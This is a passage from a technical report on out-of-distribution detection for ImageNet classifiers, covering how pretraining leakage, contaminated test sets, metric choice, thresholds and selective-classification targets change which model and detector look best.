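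A strong correlation doesn't imply strong detection either. The largest CLIP transformer had an AUROC of 84.0% on NINCO with the nearest-neighbour score. Training a linear last layer on its features and using the energy score raised the AUROC to 90.4%, with an FPR95 of 49.35%. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ViT-B, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and is about one twentieth the size of the CLIP model, had an AUROC of 95.0% and an FPR95 of 27.5% with the Mahalanobis score. The comparison is not exact because Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged over NINCO's classes, but the gap is large.

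Adaloglou and colleagues also argue for training only a last layer instead of fine-tuning the whole network. For three networks from ImageNet-21K, both versions used the energy score:

| Network | AUROC on NINCO, last layer only | AUROC on NINCO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 95.4% | 88.8% |
| ViT-L | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B hybrid | 95.9% | 92.9% |

Their evidence for CLIP is less clear. They report an average gain of 7.3 points of AUROC for the ViT-H network, but they used the energy score with the new last layer and MSP with the fine-tuned network. The two versions also had nearly the same FPR95 on NINCO, 55.4% and 55.5%.

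Müller and Hein found the opposite with Mahalanobis, which always did better on NINCO with fine-tuned features than with the original ImageNet-21K features. The choice of detector may explain the disagreement. A trained last layer can filter out features unrelated to the 1,000 classes, whereas Mahalanobis uses every direction in feature space. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the ID images from a particular OOD set, Mahalanobis gained more than ten points of AUROC on average. However, selecting those directions requires OOD images, and the best ones for one test set made detection worse on others.

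### When pretraining includes the "unseen" classes

Large pretraining sets can include the classes that a test treats as OOD, which makes all these results harder to interpret. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include the sea lion but not the fur seal, so a fur seal is OOD for an ImageNet classifier. But ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, so a network pretrained on it has already seen labelled pictures of the animal it is later supposed to detect as OOD.

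When the pretraining data includes objects that a benchmark treats as out-of-distribution, the benchmark no longer properly tests how a model reacts to the unexpected. A good score may only reflect this overlap, and it may not carry over to objects absent from both datasets. For this reason, Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet alone. The jump that Li and colleagues saw on ImageNet-OOD is what one would expect from such leakage.

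Pretraining exposure to out-of-distribution classes can be seen as useful knowledge. Someone running a wildlife classifier wants fur seals rejected and has no reason to mind that the pretraining data included them. Many of the unfamiliar inputs to a deployed system are ordinary objects that a large pretraining dataset will contain. Li and colleagues, who think classifiers are the wrong tool for out-of-distribution detection, accept that pretraining on a broad range of classes generally helps, but they insist that more data and bigger networks don't remove the underlying problem.

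To check for leakage in their results, Bitterwolf and colleagues used an ImageNet-21K classifier to identify which NINCO classes overlap with ImageNet-21K. The advantage of pretrained networks did not differ substantially between those classes and the rest. More than half of NINCO's 64 classes also come from a collection of species chosen because they are not in ImageNet-21K. Exact leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of the benefit of pretraining on NINCO, though having seen close relatives of a class can still help a network.

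A fine-tuned network may fail to reject a class even if it saw that class in pretraining. An ImageNet-21K classifier labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, yet the best detector in the study, the pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis, accepted 98% of them as ID. They were usually mistaken for sea lions. The information that separates the two animals was available from pretraining, but either the final classifier's features did not capture it or the detector did not use it.

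CLIP's training images come with captions instead of a fixed list of classes, and it is hard to say what 2 billion such images leave out. Despite this broad exposure, fine-tuned CLIP networks were mediocre detectors in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison unless they had also trained on ImageNet-12K. That extra stage raised the accuracy of one ViT-B from 86.2% to 87.0% and lowered its MSP FPR95 from 64.9% to 48.8%. Training with labels to tell thousands of additional classes apart seems to help more than just having seen them, and accuracy on the original 1,000 classes barely reflects the improvement.

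## How the test images and the metric change the result

Pretraining data can include classes that a test treats as unfamiliar. In addition, many supposedly out-of-distribution test images show objects from the classifier's own classes. A detector that accepts such an image is correct, but the test counts this as a false positive.

### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The last column below gives the calculated FPR95 of a perfect detector, which rejects every truly unfamiliar image and accepts the others at the usual rate of 95%.

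| Test set | Images with an ID object | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% | 51% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| Galil and colleagues' test images | 38.2% | 36% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the ID object is only in the background, like the oranges behind a flying fox. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it contains no ID object. Someone who judged each photograph by its main subject would count fewer errors.

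These errors hurt accurate models most, because accurate models are better at recognising the stray objects. If a share p of the test images contains ID objects, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − p) × F + p × A

where F is the share of truly unfamiliar images that the detector accepts and A is the share of the other images that it accepts. Here is an invented example with p = 41.6%, as in SSB-Hard:

| Model | F | A | Measured FPR95 |
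|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| More accurate | 45% | 80% | 60% |

The more accurate model looks five points worse, even though it is five points better on unfamiliar images. At this p, a seven-point gap in A cancels that lead. On the iNaturalist plants, the gap would have to be 195 points, which is impossible.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show the effect with a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer gave "pole" a probability of 53%, above its threshold of 38%, so it accepted the image as in-distribution and the test counted an error. A ResNet-50 with the same threshold gave its top guess, "horse cart", a probability of 9%, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected. When the team removed the Species images that contained ID objects, the transformer's false-positive rate fell by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with the stronger Mahalanobis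 detector.

Krumpl and colleagues used SSB-Hard as one of their two near-OOD sets, and some of its images contain ID objects, so their near-OOD results probably understate how much accuracy helps. But this contamination cannot explain why models trained with the newest recipes detect OOD inputs so badly. On iNaturalist, max-logit FPR95 rose from 31% with the original ResNet-50 recipe to 78% with TorchVision 2, and stray ID objects could account for at most 2.5 points of that increase.

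OOD classes that really show ID objects, such as "orange tree", may have distorted the hardest level (level 10) of the 525-model survey. Galil and colleagues sorted OOD classes by how confidently each model labelled them, so these classes would tend to collect at the hard end. Detection at level 10 was close to chance for every model, as one would expect when comparing ID images with more ID images. This could partly explain why accuracy stopped predicting detection at that level, but nobody seems to have tested it.

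### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that no automatic filter could produce a test set that was both clean and difficult, since such a filter would already have to solve the detection problem. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand:

1. They picked candidate classes from existing collections and from the web. Of the final 64 classes, 35 came from Species and 7 from a set of food photographs.
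2. They looked up each class in dictionaries, species taxonomies and Wikipedia, and dropped it if it fitted any of the names ImageNet gives to a class. The Sumatran orangutan had to go because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class. The northern elephant seal does not count as a sea lion, partly because it lacks external ears.
3. They inspected every image themselves. To help them remember 1,000 classes, the screen showed a vision transformer's five best guesses.
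4. They removed an image if an ID object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the OOD object itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

After cleaning, NINCO had 5,879 images. With MSP, vision transformers pretrained with CLIP were the best detectors on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt-B beat them on NINCO. Cleaning may not fully explain this change, because NINCO also contains different objects from the older sets.

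### Images chosen because one model failed on them

Another problem with ImageNet-O is that its creators selected difficult images by keeping those to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. When Galil and colleagues ran their 525 models on it, the ResNet-50 ranked last.

This selection effect can be strong. Suppose models A and B each accept 20% of all OOD images, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. If the test set includes only the OOD images that A accepts, A's false-positive rate is 100% by construction and B's is about 44%, although the two are equally good detectors.

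ResNet-50 is the usual baseline, and most newer models are more accurate. A comparison on ImageNet-O can therefore make it look as if accuracy improves detection, even when the newer models do better only because the images were selected to fool ResNet-50. Models similar to ResNet-50 share more of its mistakes, so this selection will lower their scores somewhat too.

### Near, far and synthetic images

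A model can do well on one kind of OOD image and badly on another. Near-OOD images test whether the model's features separate similar objects, such as a fur seal and a sea lion. An all-black picture contains no object, and nothing in training determines where the model will place it in feature space.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made 400 images for each of their 17 artificial "unit tests" and suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of that test's images. The table compares FPR95 on NINCO with FPR95 on three of these tests for two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

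| Network and detector | NINCO | Black | White | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, MSP | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ViT-B, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-B, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On the ConvNeXt, ViM beats MSP on natural photographs but classifies every black and every white image as in-distribution, and a broken or covered camera could produce such images. ViM, Mahalanobis and its variant relative Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 models.

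An average over difficulty levels can hide poor performance at one of them. Galil and colleagues also tested CLIP without any ImageNet training, scoring each image by its similarity to the class names. The best CLIP network outperformed 96% of the other models on average across all difficulty levels, but scored below the median at the hardest level. They suggest this is because class names such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" are too similar as text.

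The mix of test sets matters for the same reason. Krumpl and colleagues average results over eight test sets, three of which contain digits, tiny clothing pictures or synthetic images. An operator who expects only ordinary photographs might rank the 56 networks differently.

### The negative correlation on large datasets

The claim that detection gets worse as accuracy rises on large datasets comes mainly from Wang and colleagues. They fitted the trend to only four training methods: ordinary training, ARPL, and Outlier Exposure with two collections of extra images. They also plotted three versions of CLIP, which they left out of the fit, and only one fell near the trend.

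Their large-scale benchmark also mixes two tasks. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur or fog, and ImageNet-R contains paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. Both show known classes, so a model that confidently recognises the objects gets a worse "detection" score. The benchmark's design therefore puts accurate models at a disadvantage.

The max-logit AUROCs for the four methods show how much this matters. The SSB columns use unknown classes.

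| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-Easy | SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.92% | 86.71% | 80.28% | 75.05% |
| ARPL+CS | 63.94% | 82.77% | 79.92% | 74.60% |
| Outlier Exposure, Places images | 61.77% | 80.53% | 82.42% | 75.58% |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC-15M images | 64.12% | 82.01% | 79.37% | 72.55% |

Outlier Exposure with Places images is worst on both sets of known classes and best on both sets of unknown ones. Any correlation with accuracy across these four methods could change sign depending on which columns go into the average, so the result is weak evidence that accuracy harms the detection of unknown classes.

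### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

Even with the same test images, the two usual metrics can rank models in opposite orders. Krumpl and colleagues report these averages for two training recipes with almost the same accuracy:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| timm A2 | 79.86% | 86.74% | 55.11% |
| timm C2 | 79.97% | 83.42% | 47.52% |

A2 is better than C2 on AUROC but worse on FPR95. DINO is a more extreme case, ranking first of the 56 networks on mean FPR95 but only 26th on mean AUROC.

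One possible cause is the low end of the ID scores, which sets the threshold for FPR95 but has much less effect on AUROC. Model P below is the earlier invented example with widely spread ID scores, and model Q is new:

| Model | ID scores (mean, s.d.) | OOD scores (mean, s.d.) | Threshold | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 3 | 6, 2 | 5.07 | 87% | 68% |
| Q | 10, 2 | 7.2, 2 | 6.71 | 84% | 60% |

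P separates typical images better, but its low-scoring ID images pull its threshold down.

Averaging over detectors can produce the same disagreement even when the scores have equal spread. If the scores are also normally distributed, a model with an AUROC of 88% with each of two detectors has an FPR95 of about 49% with both. A model with AUROCs of 98% and 76% has a lower mean AUROC, 87%, but also a lower mean FPR95, about 42%, because its better detector misses few out-of-distribution inputs. C2's AUROC does vary more than A2's across detectors and test sets, with a standard deviation of 12.0 points against 9.4. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

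FPR95 and AUROC can favour different models even when results aren't averaged over detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues list each detector separately, and with the max-logit score on NINCO, a DeiT III transformer with 86.7% accuracy had an FPR95 of 56.0% and an AUROC of 77.7%. A ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy had 74.3% and 81.5%, which is worse on FPR95 but better on AUROC. The transformer accepts fewer OOD images, but those it accepts score higher relative to ID images, which lowers AUROC without affecting FPR95. The two metrics together imply that a random ID image outscores an accepted OOD image only 60–64% of the time on the transformer, compared with 75–77% on the ResNet-50.

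The choice of metric can therefore decide whether accuracy appears to matter at all. These are Pearson correlations with accuracy for the 12 networks in that study that had no pretraining, calculated from the published results:

| Detector | Accuracy and FPR95 | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.80 | +0.16 |
| Max-logit | −0.64 | −0.30 |

The more accurate networks are clearly better detectors by FPR95 with either score. Accuracy is nearly unrelated to detection by AUROC with MSP, and the more accurate networks look slightly worse with max-logit. With only 12 networks, neither AUROC correlation differs reliably from zero, but both are far from what the FPR95 column would suggest.

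### How large a gap must be to mean something

An FPR95 measured on n images has a standard error of about

√(F(1 − F)/n)

where F is the rate itself. For a rate of 38% on NINCO's 5,879 images, this is 0.63 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points. The threshold is also an estimate. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it adds little, and the total margin is roughly ±1.4 points.

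That margin is calculated as if every image were an independent draw, but NINCO's images come from only 64 classes, and the rate varies widely between them. With the max-logit score, the pretrained ViT-B accepts none of the Mexican lime cacti and 99% of the Galápagos fur seals, and the standard deviation of its rate across classes is about 31 points. For estimating how the model will do on other unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is closer to 64, which widens the margin to about ±7.6 points.

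Comparing two models on the same classes removes some of this variation, since a hard class is often hard for both. The ViT-B has an FPR95 of 37.8% and the pretrained ConvNeXt-B has 41.1%. The gap is 3.3 points, with a margin of about ±4.2 when calculated class by class. The ViT-B did better on these 64 classes, but this is only weak evidence that it would do better on others. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not choose the classes at random, so the margin is rough. It also leaves out differences between training runs.

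If other pairs of models vary by a similar amount, gaps of less than about four points on NINCO are weak evidence of which model is the better detector in general. The gaps of around 15 points between networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining well exceed that margin. A test set with more classes can resolve smaller gaps. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). With that many classes, the margin for a comparison like this one would shrink to about ±1.3 points.

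## Choosing a model that must also detect unfamiliar inputs

A developer who needs both accurate classification and OOD detection has to choose a network, a detector and a threshold together. The procedure below requires labelled test images of the known classes and, ideally, several clean sets of OOD images.

1. Set the lowest accuracy the application can tolerate and drop every model below it. No detector can rescue a classifier that mislabels too many familiar images. Above that floor, measure detection directly, because a lead of a point or two in accuracy is little evidence of better detection.
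2. Check the training recipe for label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which can damage scores based on logits. Xia and colleagues point out that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention it, so the training code is a safer guide. A model trained this way can stay on the list, but it should also be tested with a feature-based detector and with a refitted last layer.
3. Run each network with several detectors on several clean OOD sets, including near, far and simple artificial images. The best network can change with the detector, and test sets that contain familiar objects penalise accurate models.
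4. Report the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold the system will use, with a margin that reflects the number of OOD classes as well as the number of images.
5. Keep one OOD set out of all tuning and selection, and use it only to test the final choice.

FPR95 is the right figure for step 4 only if the operator can tolerate rejecting 5% of familiar images. Suppose 10,000 images arrive, of which 100 are OOD. With the max-logit score on the v1 ResNet-50, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects 495 familiar images and about 47 OOD ones, so fewer than one rejection in eleven is correct. An operator who can review only 100 false alarms needs a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images. In the report's first invented example, moving from 95% to 99% raises the share of OOD images accepted from 36% to 63%.

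The threshold can also change which model is better. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, P, one of the two invented models used to show how AUROC and FPR95 can disagree, accepts 68% of OOD images, while the other, Q, does better by accepting 60%. If the threshold accepts only 80% of familiar images, P is better because it accepts 23% of OOD images and Q accepts 29%.

Step 5 guards against choosing a combination of network and detector that scored best by chance. If 20 combinations are equally good, and each measured false-positive rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-scoring one will appear on average 5.6 points better than it is. In practice the effect is smaller, because the combinations share test images and their errors are therefore correlated. The reserved set should also contain a different kind of image from the tuning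 sets, since detectors tuned on one kind can fail on another.

Rounding can distort the comparison too. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank those images. This happened to 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The model's AUROC for telling correct predictions from mistakes was 85.85% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.90% in 64-bit. Rounding affects confident networks most, so a comparison that ignores it can make an accurate model look worse than it is. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic avoids most of the problem.

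### When higher accuracy is worth more

Higher accuracy can outweigh a large loss in detection. At the rates Xiong and colleagues measured, v2 with the max-logit score accepts about 32 more of the 100 OOD images than v1 does among the same 10,000 images, but it also classifies about 470 more of the 9,900 familiar images correctly. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, v2 is the better choice. The models are equally good when accepting an OOD image is about 15 times as harmful as misclassifying a familiar one.

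In general, the break-even cost ratio is

k = (1 − π)ΔA / (πΔF)

where π is the share of incoming images that are OOD, ΔA is the difference in accuracy and ΔF is the difference in false-positive rate. The table applies this to v1 and v2.

| OOD share | Extra OOD images v2 accepts | Extra ID images v2 classifies correctly | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 474 | 149 |
| 1% | 32 | 469 | 15 |
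| 5% | 159 | 450 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 317 | 427 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 635 | 379 | 0.6 |

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, v1 becomes the better choice once more than about 13% of images are OOD. When 1% of images are OOD, the ratio is about 10 if they all resemble the far sets and about 26 if they all resemble the near ones.

This calculation ignores which familiar images the detector rejects. Each model rejects 495 of them, but rejecting an image is useful only if the model misclassified it. If v1 rejected only mistakes and v2 only correct answers, v2 would have 7,516 correct, accepted images, slightly fewer than v1's 7,542. In the opposite case, v2 would lead by about 960. Label smoothing makes mistakes harder to identify from their scores, so v2 probably rejects fewer of them than v1 does. The true break-even ratio is then somewhat below 15.

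The calculation also assumes the operator uses the same detector on both models. The next table adds other combinations from Xiong and colleagues' results. Cost is the number of misclassified ID images plus 10 or 50 times the number of accepted OOD images. The calculation again uses 10,000 images, 1% of them OOD.

| Network and detector | Accuracy | FPR95 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
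| v1, max-logit | 76.18% | 53.02% | 2,888 | 5,009 |
| v1, NNGuide | 76.18% | 44.81% | 2,806 | 4,599 |
| v2, max-logit | 80.92% | 84.75% | 2,736 | 6,126 |
| v2, KNN | 80.92% | 55.09% | 2,440 | 4,643 |
| v2 with refitted last layer, max-logit | 80.31% | 63.11% | 2,580 | 5,105 |
| AugRevise, NNGuide | 77.70% | 43.64% | 2,644 | 4,390 |

If accepting an OOD image is 10 times as bad as a misclassification, the most accurate network, v2, is the best choice when paired with KNN. If it is 50 times as bad, the network trained from scratch with AugRevise is best. If retraining isn't an option, v1 with NNGuide beats v2 with KNN only when accepting an OOD image is more than about 46 times as bad as a misclassification. Comparing v1 and v2 with the max-logit score alone would have put that figure at 15.

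### When no OOD images are available

An operator without OOD images can still choose a detector that has worked across many training recipes. For networks trained with newer recipes or strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, though their evidence comes mainly from ResNet-50s.

Classes held out of training can stand in for unfamiliar ones. Jaeger and colleagues held out a random 40% of the classes in SVHN and in a collection of wildlife-camera photographs. The main drawbacks are that the tested network is trained on fewer classes than the deployed one, and that someone who downloads trained weights would have to repeat the whole training process.

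Held-out classes also come from the same source as the training images, so they don't show how well a model detects very different inputs. In an SVHN experiment, Jaeger and colleagues averaged the max-logit score over 50 runs, randomly switching off parts of the network in each run. This raised the error measure by 23% on held-out digits but lowered it by 1% to 2% on photographs from three other datasets.

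Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs is riskier than testing on them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network could assign bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice.

Measuring ID ranking ability (the AUROC for failure detection) doesn't require OOD images either, but it is only a weak guide to OOD detection, even when comparing networks that use the same detector. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this AUROC can rise when a classifier becomes less accurate, because the added mistakes may be easy to spot.

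*SCOD* (2024) studies selective classification in the presence of OOD data, where a system must reject both unfamiliar images and familiar ones it would misclassify. It proves that no algorithm that learns only from ID data is guaranteed to solve this problem for every possible distribution. Any method that uses only ID data therefore relies on assumptions about what OOD images look like.

The paper's method adds an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, which an operator could collect from a system in trial use. But if only 1% of inputs are OOD, 1,000 collected images will contain only about ten OOD examples. Artificial images, such as black frames and noise, can be generated without collecting any data and can at least reveal gross failures.

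### Should the system also reject its own mistakes?

So far, the procedure has counted every rejected familiar image as a false alarm, even if the network would have mislabelled it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for most systems. Papers on OOD detection usually say they aim to prevent wrong predictions, but they measure how well a detector identifies images from outside the training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also warns that ignoring the classifier's mistakes can make a detector look worse than it is.

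Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, a tester sorts the images from the highest score to the lowest, finds the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. Suppose the network classifies the first, second and fourth of five sorted images correctly and the third wrongly, and the fifth is OOD. Counting an accepted OOD image as an error gives rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so AURC is 0.20. If the misclassified image ranked fourth instead of third, AURC would fall to 0.13. If the network classified that image correctly, AURC would fall to 0.04. Both better ranking and higher accuracy therefore lower AURC.

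Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare detectors on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat simple softmax scores across the whole range. The max-logit and Mahalanobis scores did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training images. Although Jaeger and colleagues strongly support a joint target, they also found it useful to measure the detection of new classes separately. For those tests, they removed misclassified familiar images because those mistakes would have diluted the result.

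An operator may also have practical reasons to keep the two targets separate. In a wildlife survey, a blurred picture of a known species may call for another photograph, while a clear picture of an unknown species may call for an expert. A single score for "do not trust this label" cannot distinguish these cases. If a person handles every rejected image the same way, a joint target makes more sense.

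### Why the two targets conflict

The best rule for rejecting mistakes is different from the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar images, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain. To avoid mistakes, a system should accept an image x only if

maxᵧ P(y|x) ≥ 1 − c

where c is the cost of a rejection relative to a mistake. To avoid accepting OOD images, and with equal costs for the two kinds of error, it should accept x only if

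p(x|ID) / p(x|OOD) > π / (1 − π)

where π is again the OOD share. The first rule depends on how clearly the image belongs to one class rather than another. The second depends on how common such images are among familiar inputs compared with unfamiliar ones.

For example, suppose a single feature separates two equally common classes, with values normally distributed around −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and make up half of all inputs. With c = 0.1, the rules give these decisions:

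| Feature value | Top class probability | Density ratio | To avoid mistakes | To avoid OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.08 | reject | accept |
| 2 | over 0.99 | 3.99 | accept | accept |
| 6 | over 0.99 | 0.001 | accept | reject |

An input at 0 is familiar but ambiguous, while one at 6 is clearly on one side of the class boundary but unlike anything in either class. The rules sometimes agree. For example, if 60% of inputs were OOD, the second rule would also reject the input at 0. This overlap helps explain why MSP is a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

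Zhu and colleagues also found the conflict in trained networks. On CIFAR-100, MSP separated a ResNet-110's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 84.91%, compared with 77.73% for the max-logit score and 76.80% for energy. On ImageNet, several OOD detection methods were also worse than MSP at finding mistakes.

### How the target changes the winner

Xia and Bouganis (2022) combine the two targets in one loss in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. The loss is 0 for a correct accepted prediction, β for an accepted mistake and 1 − β for an accepted OOD image. The operator chooses β but usually knows little about what share of inputs will be OOD. The ranking of detectors changes with both β and the OOD share, and Xia and Bouganis recommend no single value for either.

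They also propose a detector, SIRC, that keeps MSP's ability to find mistakes while adding information from the features:

S(x) = −(1 − MSP)(1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

Here, s is a second score that tends to be lower for OOD images. The constant a is three standard deviations below the average s for familiar images, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. For most familiar images, the exponential term is small, so SIRC ranks them in almost the same order as MSP does. If s is unusually low, the term grows and lowers the SIRC score.

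The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with an error rate of 19.01%. All thresholds accept 95% of correctly classified images. The SIRC version shown uses the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The last two columns give the combined number of accepted mistakes and accepted OOD images per 10,000 inputs, calculated from the published rates.

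| Detector | Mistakes accepted | OOD images accepted | Total errors, 1% OOD | Total errors, 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.13% | 43.25% | 1,024 | 2,658 |
| Energy | 69.79% | 35.32% | 1,349 | 2,429 |
| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% | 1,509 | 2,650 |
| SIRC | 52.10% | 34.98% | 1,015 | 2,244 |

Energy is clearly better than MSP when judged only by the OOD column. But when 1% of the images are OOD, it accepts 8 fewer OOD images and 332 more mistakes than MSP. At that share, energy is the better choice only if accepting an OOD image is more than about 42 times as harmful as accepting a mistake. SIRC has the lowest total in both columns, but its average combines very different results. It accepted 11% of noise images, compared with MSP's 57%, and was no better than MSP on new classes that resembled the known ones.

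The best choice of trained network can also depend on whether it must detect OOD inputs or its own mistakes. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an outlier. This greatly improved OOD detection, but it also lowered confidence in correct answers, which made mistakes harder to find.

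Their alternative, OpenMix, adds a "reject" class during training. It blends each familiar image with an outlier and, unlike ordinary mixup, divides the label between the familiar class and the reject class. At test time, the network ignores the reject class and uses MSP. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the reject class and the blending improved AURC only when used together.

The next table compares four ways of training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, all scored with MSP. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* recommends "flat minima", which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much and needs no outlier images.

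| Training | Accuracy | Mistakes accepted | OOD images accepted | Total errors, 1% OOD | Total errors, 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.91% | 30.15% | 40.83% | 163 | 2,103 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.53% | 38.78% | 3.49% | 175 | 261 |
| Flat minima | 96.55% | 25.20% | 26.83% | 113 | 1,385 |
| OpenMix | 97.16% | 22.08% | 16.86% | 79 | 874 |

The totals are approximate because the two published acceptance rates probably use slightly different thresholds. Flat minima and OpenMix both improve on ordinary training in every column, so a method can get better at OOD detection without getting worse at finding mistakes. But Outlier Exposure is the worst of the four methods when 1% of inputs are OOD and the best when half are. If accepting a misclassified input and accepting an OOD input are equally harmful, Outlier Exposure overtakes OpenMix once about 8% of inputs are OOD.
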